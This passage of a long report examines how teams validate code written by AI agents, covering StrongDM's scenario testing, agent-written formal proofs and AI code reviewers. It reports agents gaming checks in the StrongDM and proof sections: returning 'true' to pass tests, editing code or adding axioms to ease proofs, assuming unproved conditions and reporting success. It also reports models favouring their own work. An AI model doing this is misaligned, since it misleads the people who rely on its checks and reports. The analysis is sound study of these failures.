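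Gergely, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, is less satisfied with Spotify's account. Outages on 20 May, 17 June and 24 June disrupted the release of new podcast episodes. The first happened because Spotify had added a check on episodes without connecting it properly to the publishing step. On 24 June, Gergely emailed Spotify about the problem before its automated alerts went off, and the company corrected its published timeline after a complaint. Gergely thinks Spotify has put AI adoption ahead of reliability. The outages are well documented, but Gergely's explanation is an opinion, and Singer attributes the June delays to ordinary mistakes in alerting and capacity planning.

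Spotify had more outages in the autumn. User reports peaked at more than 19,000 during one on 29 September, according to Reuters' *Spotify and Claude recover after brief outage in US* (2026). Ramesh (2026), in *Spotify back online after outage triggers more than 14,000 user reports*, describes another in November that mainly affected logins. Neither article gives a cause. Working out whether the incident rate changed would require consistent counts from before and after the increase in changes, which a list of outages doesn't provide.

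Honeycomb averaged about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024. Its *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. In both quarters, engineers merged about 2.5 times as many pull requests as in the baseline period, so incidents per pull request were about 31% below the baseline in the first quarter and 15% above it in the second. Honeycomb concludes that incidents are rising roughly in line with the number of changes. It has had no spectacular failure caused by AI, but the extra incidents have put a real strain on its teams.

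To merge 2.5 times as many changes with no more incidents than before, Honeycomb would have to cut incidents per change by 60%. It has decided that trying to keep incidents from rising won't work, and now aims to make each failure easy to contain. That is reasonable if the failures are short outages, but less so if some of them corrupt customers' data.

### Can older codebases afford it?

Cate accepts that adding a system like Twill's to existing software is much harder than building it from the start, especially for medium-sized teams. Old code may have no staging copy of its payment system, or may depend on machines that the test servers can't imitate. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) explained that in December 2025 the automated checks for the company's background coding agent ran only on one type of Linux server. But Spotify's iPhone app needs Apple computers for testing, and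 some of its other systems use different processors.

The running costs are high too. Twill consistently spends more on continuous integration than on AI. Costs multiply because agents submit more changes and each failure leads to another check that runs on every change. If the number of pull requests triples and each test run uses twice as much computing time, the bill rises sixfold. Retries add to the bill, and the share of Twill's pull requests that landed in two commits or fewer fell from 67% to 53% between August and September. Slack's *Infrastructure Observability for Changing the Spend Curve* reports that the messaging company's engineers worked for two years to control this kind of spending and achieved a tenfold reduction relative to baseline growth.

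Slow tests also waste the time that agents save. Honeycomb points out that a 15-minute test run is tolerable after an hour of coding, but takes three times as long as the coding when an agent writes a change in five minutes. In March, its engineers halved the time its main builds took, while the number of builds a day roughly doubled.

One reply is that AI has also made these systems less work to build. Honeycomb's engineers used it to write several internal tools they had never had time for. A team also doesn't have to bring all its old code up to standard first. Twill's coverage requirement applies only to changed lines, and some of its guards allow the current amount of duplicated code, for example, but block any increase. Both methods would suit a 15-year-old system, but they wouldn't supply a staging environment or make its tests faster, and those improvements would probably take the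 most work.

Honeycomb itself is more pessimistic about large, heavily regulated companies. It doubts that a typical bank could reproduce its results, and blames an unwillingness to change how people work more than the regulations. Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Code Quality* that a team has three options when changes arrive faster than its checks can handle: add checking capacity, slow the agents down or lower its standards. For an old system with weak tests, slowing the agents down may be the cheapest option, though it gives up some of the speed that the company bought them for.

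### New kinds of failure

Twill builds many of its checks after something goes wrong, and Cate describes them as partly "scar tissue". A fair objection is that such a system will be best at catching bugs that have already happened. Twill already had a design system and automated screenshots of every component, but the misplaced menu button got through because the screenshots were taken only at desktop width. In *The role of engineers in the software factory*, Cate (2026) admits to having forgotten about that part of the system during the rebuild.

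Cate's reply is to look for every bug of the same kind. The team turned on phone-width screenshots for every component, including internal pages that probably nobody opens on a phone. These showed nine smaller layout faults and several pages that needed proper mobile menus. The team then built a detector that checks whether any element overlaps another or sticks out of its container, so it can catch new faults of these types.

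Gradual rollout and monitoring handle surprises better because they can detect symptoms without anyone having to predict the cause. But someone still has to choose which symptoms to monitor. Singer says each release of Spotify's app can look healthy while small regressions build up over many releases. Spotify, in material promoting its experimentation software, gives the example of a 0.2% drop in a measure that nobody was watching. If every weekly release caused a drop like that, the measure would be about 10% lower after a year. A team that compares each version only with the one before would probably approve all 52 releases. Comparing the current version with one from six months earlier would reveal the decline, but only if the team had thought to track that measure.

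## Can software be validated if nobody reads its code?

Twill's gates still send some changes, such as those to the database, to a person. StrongDM, whose software controls who can log in to other companies' systems, went further and set up a team that neither writes nor reads code. The team relies on testing the running program, at a volume no human testers could match. Other developers have agents prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. With both approaches, people still have to describe what the program should do, and either approach can miss a mistake in that description.

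### StrongDM's software factory

Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, started the team with two colleagues in July 2025. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) writes that the team's rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. He adds that a team has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 per engineer per day on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. People decide what the software should do and which situations it has to handle. Agents then write, test and revise it until it behaves as intended.

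McCarthy traces the idea to late 2024. Before then, agents that worked on a program for a long time accumulated errors until it collapsed. With a revised version of Claude 3.5, agents' further work began to make programs more correct.

The agents still didn't get far until the team gave them tests, which they soon began to pass by writing code that simply returned "true". If the only test of access-control software checks that an administrator can open the payroll database, a function that returns "true" for every request passes the test and lets everyone else in too.

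An agent can also rewrite a test that sits in the codebase, so the team turned to scenarios. A scenario describes a user's whole task. For example, a new accountant might ask for the finance folder over Slack, get it, and lose access after moving to another department. StrongDM often keeps scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them, much as machine-learning researchers hold back data to check that a model hasn't just memorised the answers. An AI judge decides whether the software's behaviour in a scenario would have satisfied the user. StrongDM uses a judge because much of its software contains AI, whose replies can vary in wording and still be right.

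The team reports the result as "satisfaction", the fraction of observed runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. This average can hide a serious fault. If the team ran 100 scenarios 30 times each, and the only runs to fail were the 30 that tested whether a dismissed employee loses access, satisfaction would still be 99%.

To run so many scenarios, StrongDM built working copies of six services its software depends on: Okta (which manages employees' logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. It calls these copies the Digital Twin Universe. The real services limit how many requests a customer can send and may treat too many as abuse. The copies let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on a live system.

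The programmer Simon Willison visited the team in October 2025 and describes the visit in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026). After three months, the team already had the copies working, with a swarm of simulated employees using them. Willison likens the scenarios to testing by an aggressive outside QA team, which is expensive but very effective. He was less impressed by the token budget, because at $20,000 a month per engineer the method would interest only companies with very profitable products.

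### What has come out since

StrongDM has published little evidence on whether the method works. Its *Weather Report* (2026), a series of updates from February and March, covers which AI models the factory uses but gives no defect counts or satisfaction scores. Delinea, a larger security company, completed its purchase of StrongDM in March (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*).

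Outsiders could examine some of the code, because the team released CXDB, a program of about 32,000 lines that stores agents' conversations. In *Building Attractor*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one reader spent a few minutes with the code and found several likely bugs, though the reader didn't know the program well enough to be certain. The program silently ignored some errors, and in places it decided what to do by searching for words in its own error messages. A team member promised to set agents to work on the problems and conceded that human experts could still generally outperform the models. A scenario would expose a silently ignored error only if the error occurred during the run and changed something the judge could see.

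Two later announcements involve more checking, but neither shows that the team changed its own practice. In March, Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, announced a customer product with Delinea that can require a person to use such a key to approve an agent's release. In September, Delinea began using Claude Mythos 5.1 to examine its internal code for storing and rotating passwords and other credentials (Lagonsin, 2026, *Delinea joins Anthropic project to test identity security*). That code may or may not include anything the factory produced.

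### How much do 3,000 clean runs prove?

Suppose a program fails in a fraction p of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1%. The program could still fail more often than that, but a program that did would produce 3,000 clean runs less than one time in 20. A 0.1% failure rate can still be too high. At a company that handles 100,000 access requests a day, it would mean 100 wrong decisions daily.

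StrongDM's copies make 3,000 runs cheap, so the number of runs is seldom the limiting factor. The assumptions matter more.

| What lies behind the 3,000 clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| Independent runs that resemble real use, and a perfect judge | 0.1% |
| The same, but the judge notices only half of all failures | 0.2% |
| 30 scenarios run 100 times each, with every repeat giving the same result | About 10% |
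| Scenarios that leave out 2% of real use | About 2.1%, if everything they leave out fails |

Repeating a scenario adds information only if the program can behave differently from one run to the next. A team that wants a lower bound may therefore need to think up more scenarios, not just use more computing time to rerun the existing ones. Real users will also do things no scenario covers, such as requesting access from two departments at once.

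Retries also make a clean test result less reliable. Suppose an agent produces one version after another, each of which fails 4% of the time, and the team accepts the first to get through 100 runs without a failure. Each version has a 1.7% chance of doing so, but the chance that at least one of 50 versions will is 57%. The team would then wrongly conclude that the accepted version fails at most 3% of the time. Hiding the scenarios from the agent doesn't prevent this. If the agent also learns why each version failed, it can fit the program to the scenarios without reading them. A team can avoid both problems by saving some scenarios for a final check and replacing them after use.

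The judge's mistakes affect the satisfaction score directly. If s is the true share of good runs, a is the chance that the judge passes a good run, and b is the chance that it passes a bad one, then:

reported satisfaction = a × s + b × (1 − s)

If the true score is 0.80, a judge that passes every good run and half the bad ones reports 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.90. Anyone who knows a and b, the shares of good and bad runs that the judge passes, can calculate the true score from the reported one. But finding b requires people to identify some bad runs and check how many the judge passes. If the judge passed 10 of only 20 bad runs, b could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, and a reported score of 0.90 would be compatible with a true score between 0.63 and 0.86.

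McCarthy's account doesn't include the number of runs, the score a release needs or the judge's error rate, so outsiders can't make this correction. The judge may also share the coding agent's misunderstandings, and would then pass runs it should fail. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that no industry standard defines what satisfaction score is good enough. A customer who hears that the software scored 97% can't tell whether that is good enough.

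### When the copy differs from the real service

A scenario can also succeed only because the copied service behaves differently from the real one. According to Willison, the team had coding agents build a copy from a service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, then required them to work with the most popular public client libraries, which are the code that other programs use to connect to the service. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that the team compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences in behaviour.

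The client libraries are a good check because other people wrote them. If an agent misreads Okta's documentation, it might build the same mistake into both the copy and StrongDM's product, and the two would still work together. A library that works with the real Okta would probably fail on that copy, but only if it uses the feature the agent misunderstood.

The rule of three also limits what comparison with the live service can show. If 300 randomly chosen requests get the same answer from the copy and the live service, up to 1% of requests could still get different answers. Differences in timing are particularly easy to miss. Suppose the live service took a minute to report an employee's dismissal, while the copy reported it instantly. The dismissal scenario would succeed every time on the copy, but in real use dismissed employees would keep their access for another minute.

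The copies' main advantage, that they have no request limits, can also hide faults. A program that sends Slack ten times too many requests works well with the copy but stalls on the real service. The team could add the limits to the copy for some runs if it knows what they are.

Copies also go out of date. In November, Willison (2026) quoted Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, on agents that had rewritten curl in another programming language. In the roughly three weeks this took, curl's developers fixed just over 200 bugs, and the rewrites had none of those fixes. A copy of Slack needs a bug fix only if the fix changes how Slack responds. A team could replay a sample of requests on the live service every night to find out when the copy has fallen behind. The production engineer Dave Beckett warns that a simulator's model of a system becomes a problem itself.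 StrongDM now has to maintain six more programs whose code nobody reads.

### Proof instead of sampling

Running more scenarios lowers the bound on the failure rate but never brings it to zero. A proof can cover every possible input. Somebody first has to write the requirement as a formal specification, a statement in a mathematical language. For the shop's free-delivery rule, with totals in pence, it might be:

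for every total t, if t ≥ 5,000 then fee(t) = 0

An agent writes the code and a proof that the code satisfies this statement, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step. Because the checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, people don't have to read the proof or trust the agent. The proof also covers an order of exactly £50, even if nobody thought to test one.

Such proofs used to take experts years, but agents have made them much faster to produce in 2026. De Moura created Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. In February, he noted in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) that agents had built a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks but that AI couldn't yet prove it correct. In March, he reported in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) that ten agents had built a small programming language over a weekend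 and proved 52 theorems about it, while he wrote no code himself.

Agents also wrote and verified a version of zlib, a widely used compression library. They proved that any data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes) comes back unchanged after compression and decompression. The proof took 32,000 lines, according to a conference summary by AI Engineer (2026). kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that more than 105 million automated test runs exposed no memory errors in the verified code but uncovered two bugs outside it. One bug let a 156-byte file crash the unverified code that opens zip archives. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs and every Lean proof assumes to be correct.

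The largest of these projects concerns xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of human-written code. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how the researchers verified it with Claude Code in 102 days. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, about 240 for every line of the system. It proves, among other things, that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of several listed errors, however the work of eight processors overlaps and even if the power fails. The project uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it. It also took a lot of human effort. The researchers designed the overall approach and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

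Agents do less well when they have to produce both the code and the proof for a whole project without such guidance. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 43 projects based on real repositories, each with a formal specification and a 90-minute limit. GPT-5.5 completed 27 and Claude Opus 4.8 eight. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual requirements, but a project counted as complete only if the agent proved all of its requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these scores are probably out of date.

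### Who checks the specification?

The formal delivery rule requires free delivery at £50 and above but doesn't mention smaller orders, so a function that always returns zero satisfies it. This is the "return true" shortcut again, now with a valid proof. A second statement, that orders below £50 are charged the standard fee, rules it out. But if someone had written "t > 5,000" by mistake, an agent could prove that incorrect code met the rule. Neither statement resolves the question about discount codes, which only the shop can answer.

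On its own, the zlib theorem has the same weakness. A program that did no compression would return the data unchanged and satisfy the theorem. The project therefore needed other proofs about the compression method itself.

Tobias Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, ran into these problems with real software. For *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), Philipp had agents write encryption and secure-messaging software in SPARK, a language designed for verification. The prover confirmed 49,280 conditions, but they differ greatly in strength. They establish that some basic encryption functions compute the right result. For all the network protocols and the newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers, they establish only that the code avoids certain run-time errors, such as reading outside a block of memory.

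One program used SSH, a standard for secure remote login. Both sides of an SSH connection derive their encryption keys from several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered the order. When Philipp tested the program with OpenSSH, an established implementation, the initial connection worked but the first encrypted message failed. A test between two copies of the agent's program might have passed, because both would have made the same mistake and derived matching keys.

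Philipp estimates that agents cut human effort by a factor of 20 to 40. The estimate is based mainly on one encryption method, which took a junior developer about six weeks and Philipp roughly six hours of supervision. But the agents also wrote the specifications, so the main human task became reviewing those specifications against the published standards.

Proof tools can find some mistakes in a specification. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a requirement was impossible to meet or that several requirements contradicted one another. These proofs exposed errors that the researchers had missed when reviewing the specifications by hand. Such proofs can't expose the error in "more than £50", which is consistent but isn't what the shop wants. Worked examples can expose it, because a shop manager who can't read formal logic can still see that a customer who spends exactly £50 shouldn't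 be charged for delivery.

Even a correct specification can leave out something important. The xv6 theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a computer that stayed silent would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to confirm that it responds. Their proofs also don't show that a program's data is hidden from other programs, which many users would expect of a "verified" operating system.

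Agents also try to cheat on proofs. When one couldn't prove part of xv6, it changed the operating system's code to make the proof easier. In another attempt it added an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. The researchers caught the code change because the agent had no permission to change the official code, and they caught the axiom because an automated report listed every axiom the final theorem depended on. Philipp's agent had its prover assume conditions it had failed to establish, then reported success. After he banned that, the agent excluded parts of the code from verification.

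### Is it like trusting a compiler?

Programmers seldom read the machine code a compiler produces from their source code. Some commenters in the Hacker News discussion argued that reading an agent's code will soon seem just as pointless.

Compilers earned trust in several ways. Conformance suites run thousands of small programs with known results. Translation validation checks, one program at a time, that the machine code does what the source code requires. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof of its main translation steps. In 2011, researchers tested compilers with randomly generated programs and found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation steps, but found some in an unverified part.

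But most programmers had stopped reading machine code long before CompCert existed, even though their compilers had plenty of bugs. Reuse probably did more than proof to make compilers trustworthy. Millions of programs pass through the same compiler, so somebody is likely to run into a serious fault, and fixing it helps everyone. An agent's change to a company's delivery rules is new code with one user, so nobody else will find its bugs first.

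The comparison works best when an agent translates something that already has an exact meaning. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another, with about two days of human effort. The company could define a correct translation once and apply the definition to every statement. A team moving an old program to a new language can similarly require the new version to behave like the old one, although that also preserves its bugs.

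Software can also be validated without anyone reading its code when a proof covers the finished product. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the machine code of xv6, so they don't have to trust the compiler. In one place, the compiler had replaced a division by 360 with a shift and a multiplication by a very large constant. The proof establishes that the two are equivalent, which a human reader would struggle to see.

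Most requests to coding agents are much vaguer than code. A programming language defines what "≥" means, whereas "orders of £50 or more ship free" leaves the agent to decide how to treat discounts, refunds and gift cards. Many such choices don't matter to anyone, so one participant in the discussion went too far in arguing that a specification detailed enough to settle them all would be as complex as the code. But somebody has to know which choices do matter, and people often find out only when they see the program do something they didn't want.

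Agents are also less stable than compilers. A small change to a request, or running the same request again, can produce a very different program. If a team kept only the specification and regenerated the code each time, two operations that used to run well together might interfere with each other in one build and not in the next. StrongDM distributes its coding agent, Attractor, as a specification without code, so every user gets a different program. A team can avoid most of this instability by keeping the generated code and having agents change it in small steps, but then it has to maintain a codebase that nobody understands.

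An agent can also edit the tests, specifications, scenarios and proof settings used to check its work unless the team prevents it, whereas a compiler cannot edit its conformance suite.

For access software, a team could combine proofs and scenarios. It could prove that a deactivated account can't open anything, because that rule is important and short enough to state formally. Scenarios are better suited to testing whether the accountant finds the request process confusing. The proof would still assume that the software learns about the deactivation. To check that, the team would have to deactivate an account on the real Okta and see how long the account keeps working.

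## Can AI reviewers share the oversight with people?

Few teams can prove their software correct or run thousands of scenarios against it. A more common response to slow human review is to have a second AI system review each change. This AI reviewer reads the proposed code and reports problems or approves it, unlike StrongDM's AI judge, which looks at how the finished program behaves. AI reviewers comment on many changes that people would only skim, and developers act on a fair share of the comments. But they also miss many faults, and adding another AI reviewer helps less than one might expect.

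### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewer receives only the diff, the lines that a change adds and removes. Suppose an agent rewrites the shop's delivery function to expect pounds. The diff doesn't show that the basket, in another file, keeps its totals in pence. A reviewer with access to the whole repository can open that file. One that can also run code can place a 60p order and see that it ships free, because the function reads 60 pence as £60.

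Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had the repository and could run code than when it had only the diff. OpenAI's earlier CriticGPT, the subject of *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), was designed for simpler tasks and didn't suit everyday use.

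CodeRabbit, the most installed code review app on GitHub's marketplace in March 2026, collects even more context. It maps which parts of the code depend on one another, runs more than 25 conventional checking tools, and draws on past issues and developers' earlier feedback (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*).

An AI reviewer usually flags more possible problems than a developer wants to read, so it has to filter them. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes several agents that examine a change in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem. A verification step then checks each possible problem against what the code does. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and attaches them to the relevant lines. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

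Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding which findings to post:

value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose an uncaught bug wastes two hours, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five because developers take later comments less seriously. The comment is then worth posting if it has more than a 12% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only 15 minutes, the chance has to be above 75%. OpenAI chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many.

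The team also has to decide whether the AI reviewer's findings can block a merge. Anthropic's reviewer posts comments, and its result on GitHub is always "neutral", which neither approves nor blocks the change. A team can add its own rule that blocks a merge when the reviewer reports a serious bug.

### Dividing the work

In the most common arrangements, either an AI reviewer reads the code first and a person decides, or a person leads the review and the AI adds comments. GitHub instead divides the work by subject, leaving people to handle architectural trade-offs, mentoring, and questions such as whether to build a feature.

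Open-source projects already show something like this division. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared comments by human and AI reviewers in 300 projects. More than 95% of the AI agents' comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect. People did this too, but they also asked what the code's author intended, discussed tests and passed on knowledge. When an agent started a review, the review ended with the agent's first comment 85% to 87% of the time, so there was seldom a conversation to learn from.

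*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, examines whether AI reviewers speed up review, using 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects. It splits each project's history into a period before generative AI, one with language models that mainly wrote comments, and one with agents that could look up context and run tools.

| How the project adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Days to a decision per 1,000 changed lines, before AI | Change by the agent period |
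| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| Slowly at first, then agents rapidly | 32% | 10.4 | −4.5 |
| Language models early and heavily | 22% | 5.4 | No significant change |

Dividing by the number of lines may exaggerate the improvement. In the first two groups, agents were more often involved in large changes, and if reading time grows more slowly than length, large changes look fast on this measure. But reviews that an agent started were less likely to take more than two days, so some of the gain is probably real.

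The study found no matching improvement in quality, but its measure of quality is weak. It counts warning signs in the review process, such as a change of more than 500 lines, rather than defects. Reviews involving AI had more of these signs than reviews by people alone. The difference came mainly from one sign, which applies when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A team that runs one AI reviewer on every change will trigger that sign however good the reviews are.

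More worryingly, in 75% to 95% of the reviews that an agent started or several agents joined, the agents summarised the change and a person then replied with a single short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change. The record contains both an AI review and a human review, but the person may have relied mainly on the agent's summary, the overreliance that supervisors are prone to.

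### What developers do with the comments

Lin and colleagues collected 332,693 CodeRabbit comments from 239 projects, up to September 2025, and analysed the 31,073 that had received a reply. They used GPT-5.1 to classify the replies, after checking its classifications of 297 replies against their own. Developers accepted 36.4% of these comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

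About a quarter of comments with replies were false alarms. In one, CodeRabbit warned that some code would load new pages forever, but the server already controlled when to stop. Many other rejected suggestions were technically valid but unwanted, such as adding error handling to a prototype. The share of accepted comments rose by about half a percentage point a month.

These rates cover only the 9% of comments that got a reply. Developers can fix a problem or ignore a comment without replying, so the true acceptance rate could be higher or lower.

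Lin and colleagues suggest training a small model to predict which comments developers will reject, and hiding those. Their best version caught 87% of the rejected comments, and 68% of the comments it flagged had been rejected. However, if developers reject 56% of all comments, the filter would also hide about half of the comments they would have accepted or discussed.

Other studies report very different rates, largely because they count different things:

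- **Code suggestions adopted.** In *Human-AI Synergy*, projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. More than half of the unadopted AI suggestions were either wrong or had prompted the developer to fix the problem another way, according to Zhong and colleagues' summary, so some of them were still useful.
- **Comments followed by a change.** At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. For pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's own agent, the figure was 46%.
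- **Findings marked as wrong.** At Anthropic, engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. An engineer who ignores a false alarm without marking it doesn't count, so the real rate could be much higher.

Anthropic also reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. In one case, the reviewer flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said they wouldn't have noticed the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell these reviewers. Their figures are decent evidence that the comments are useful, but they don't measure how many faults the reviewers missed.

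### How many faults get past

To count misses, researchers need changes that they already know are wrong. For *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) chose 90 patches (proposed fixes) that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, but 55 were wrong, and stronger tests exposed most of them. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, whose tool requires every change to pass an AI review.

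Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort. They could read the repository and write and run their own tests. Even at high effort, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong patches, Sonnet 49% and Haiku 51%. At low effort, they accepted 65% to 78%. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers rejected about 9% of the correct patches.

These error rates matter a great deal if the reviewer can block a merge. The stronger tests reject about 17% of the Django patches that pass the original tests. Out of 1,000 passing patches, a reviewer with Opus's 45% miss rate and the average false-alarm rate would block 92 of the 167 wrong patches, along with 75 correct ones. The share of wrong patches among those it accepted would fall from 17% to 9%, but nearly half of its rejections would be mistakes. Someone would have to check the rejections before the team could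 rely on them.

The evaluation was deliberately hard, because every fault had already got past one set of tests. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the written request may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. The Opus reviews cost only about nine cents each, while Anthropic's product costs around 200 times as much and may catch more faults.

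### Why a second reviewer may add little

If one reviewer misses nearly half of these faults, an obvious remedy is to use two. Suppose each misses a fault with probability p. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². Otherwise the result also depends on r, the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both reviewers always miss the same faults:

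P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The table shows the result when each reviewer misses 30% of faults.

| Correlation (r) | Faults that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 15.3% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 25.8% | 14% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

If two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second costs as much to run as the first but catches only about half as many of the faults the first missed as an independent reviewer would. Misses can be correlated because some faults are hard for any reviewer to find, because the models learned from similar data, or because both reviewers lack the same fact. For example, if nobody wrote down that the £50 counts after any discount, ten reviewers could all miss the error.

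Adding more reviewers has a limited benefit when their errors are correlated. If the errors of every pair of n reviewers have the same correlation r, the group is worth about n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent reviewers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, which made them worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than 2.6. The judges were classifying text, so the exact figure may not apply to code review.

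Models from different companies can make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Those models are old, but the errors of newer ones won't necessarily be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

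### A different model or a fresh start

Song (2026) tested pairs of reviewers in *When Does a Second Model Help?* Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, and each contained five planted errors. In a new session, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors. GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude had found. Both models missed the other 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses was roughly 0.3.

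The mixed pair found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the small difference could be chance. So much of the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song also matched findings to errors automatically, so a comment that pointed to the right line for the wrong reason could have counted as finding the error. Song also couldn't verify some records of Claude's reviews.

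The reviewer's ability also mattered in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which two models solved 116 programming-contest problems and reviewed each other's solutions. The reviewer couldn't run the code and returned a final program instead of comments. The table gives the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

| Who wrote the draft | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed it | GPT-5.5 reviewed it |
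| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, the results differed from Claude's unreviewed programs in 16 cases, of which three improved and 13 failed. Claude's review greatly improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but having Claude write the program instead gave a slightly higher pass rate at half the cost. A reviewer that only comments can't break a working program directly, but its comments can lead to a break if the coding agent follows all of them.

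A fresh session is a cheaper way to gain some independence. In the earlier *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) scored reviews by combining the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that were right. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, while a second review in the conversation that had produced the material scored 21.7%. A single review in that conversation scored 27.1%, which isn't significantly lower than the fresh session's score. So a fresh session matters most when a team wants a second review. The benefit was clearer for writing tests, where models that hadn't seen the faulty code caught more of the faults.

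Many projects don't use a different reviewer. In *Human-AI Synergy*, an agent reviewed agent-written code in 928 conversations, and in 94% of them it was the same agent that had written the code.

### Do models favour their own work?

Even a model that can recognise a fault might rate its own code too highly. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested this by having models choose between two solutions to short programming tasks. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. Gemini and DeepSeek also preferred Claude's solutions in 63% to 64% of the same cases, so Claude's choices did not necessarily reflect favouritism. Much of the gap between Claude's rate and theirs came from Claude's preference for documented code. Once the researchers had removed differences in style, no model showed a significant preference for its own work.

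In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported a more serious bias. On tasks drawn from Epoch's own work, recent models preferred their own output to better human work. These tasks were longer and more open-ended than the programming exercises, so removing differences in style might not be enough to correct the bias.

OpenAI's coding agent and reviewer use the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught fewer known bugs in the agent's code than in human-written code, and that its performance fell faster on the agent's code when it was given less computation. The reviewer may favour code written by its own model, but the bugs in the agent's code may also have been harder to find.

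A person and an AI reviewer may miss different faults, which would make them more useful together than two AI reviewers. None of these studies measured how often people and AI reviewers miss the same faults. The overlap probably grows when the person reads the AI's summary first, so a team that wants an independent opinion could ask people to record their concerns before they see the summary.

### A healthcare platform without a programmer

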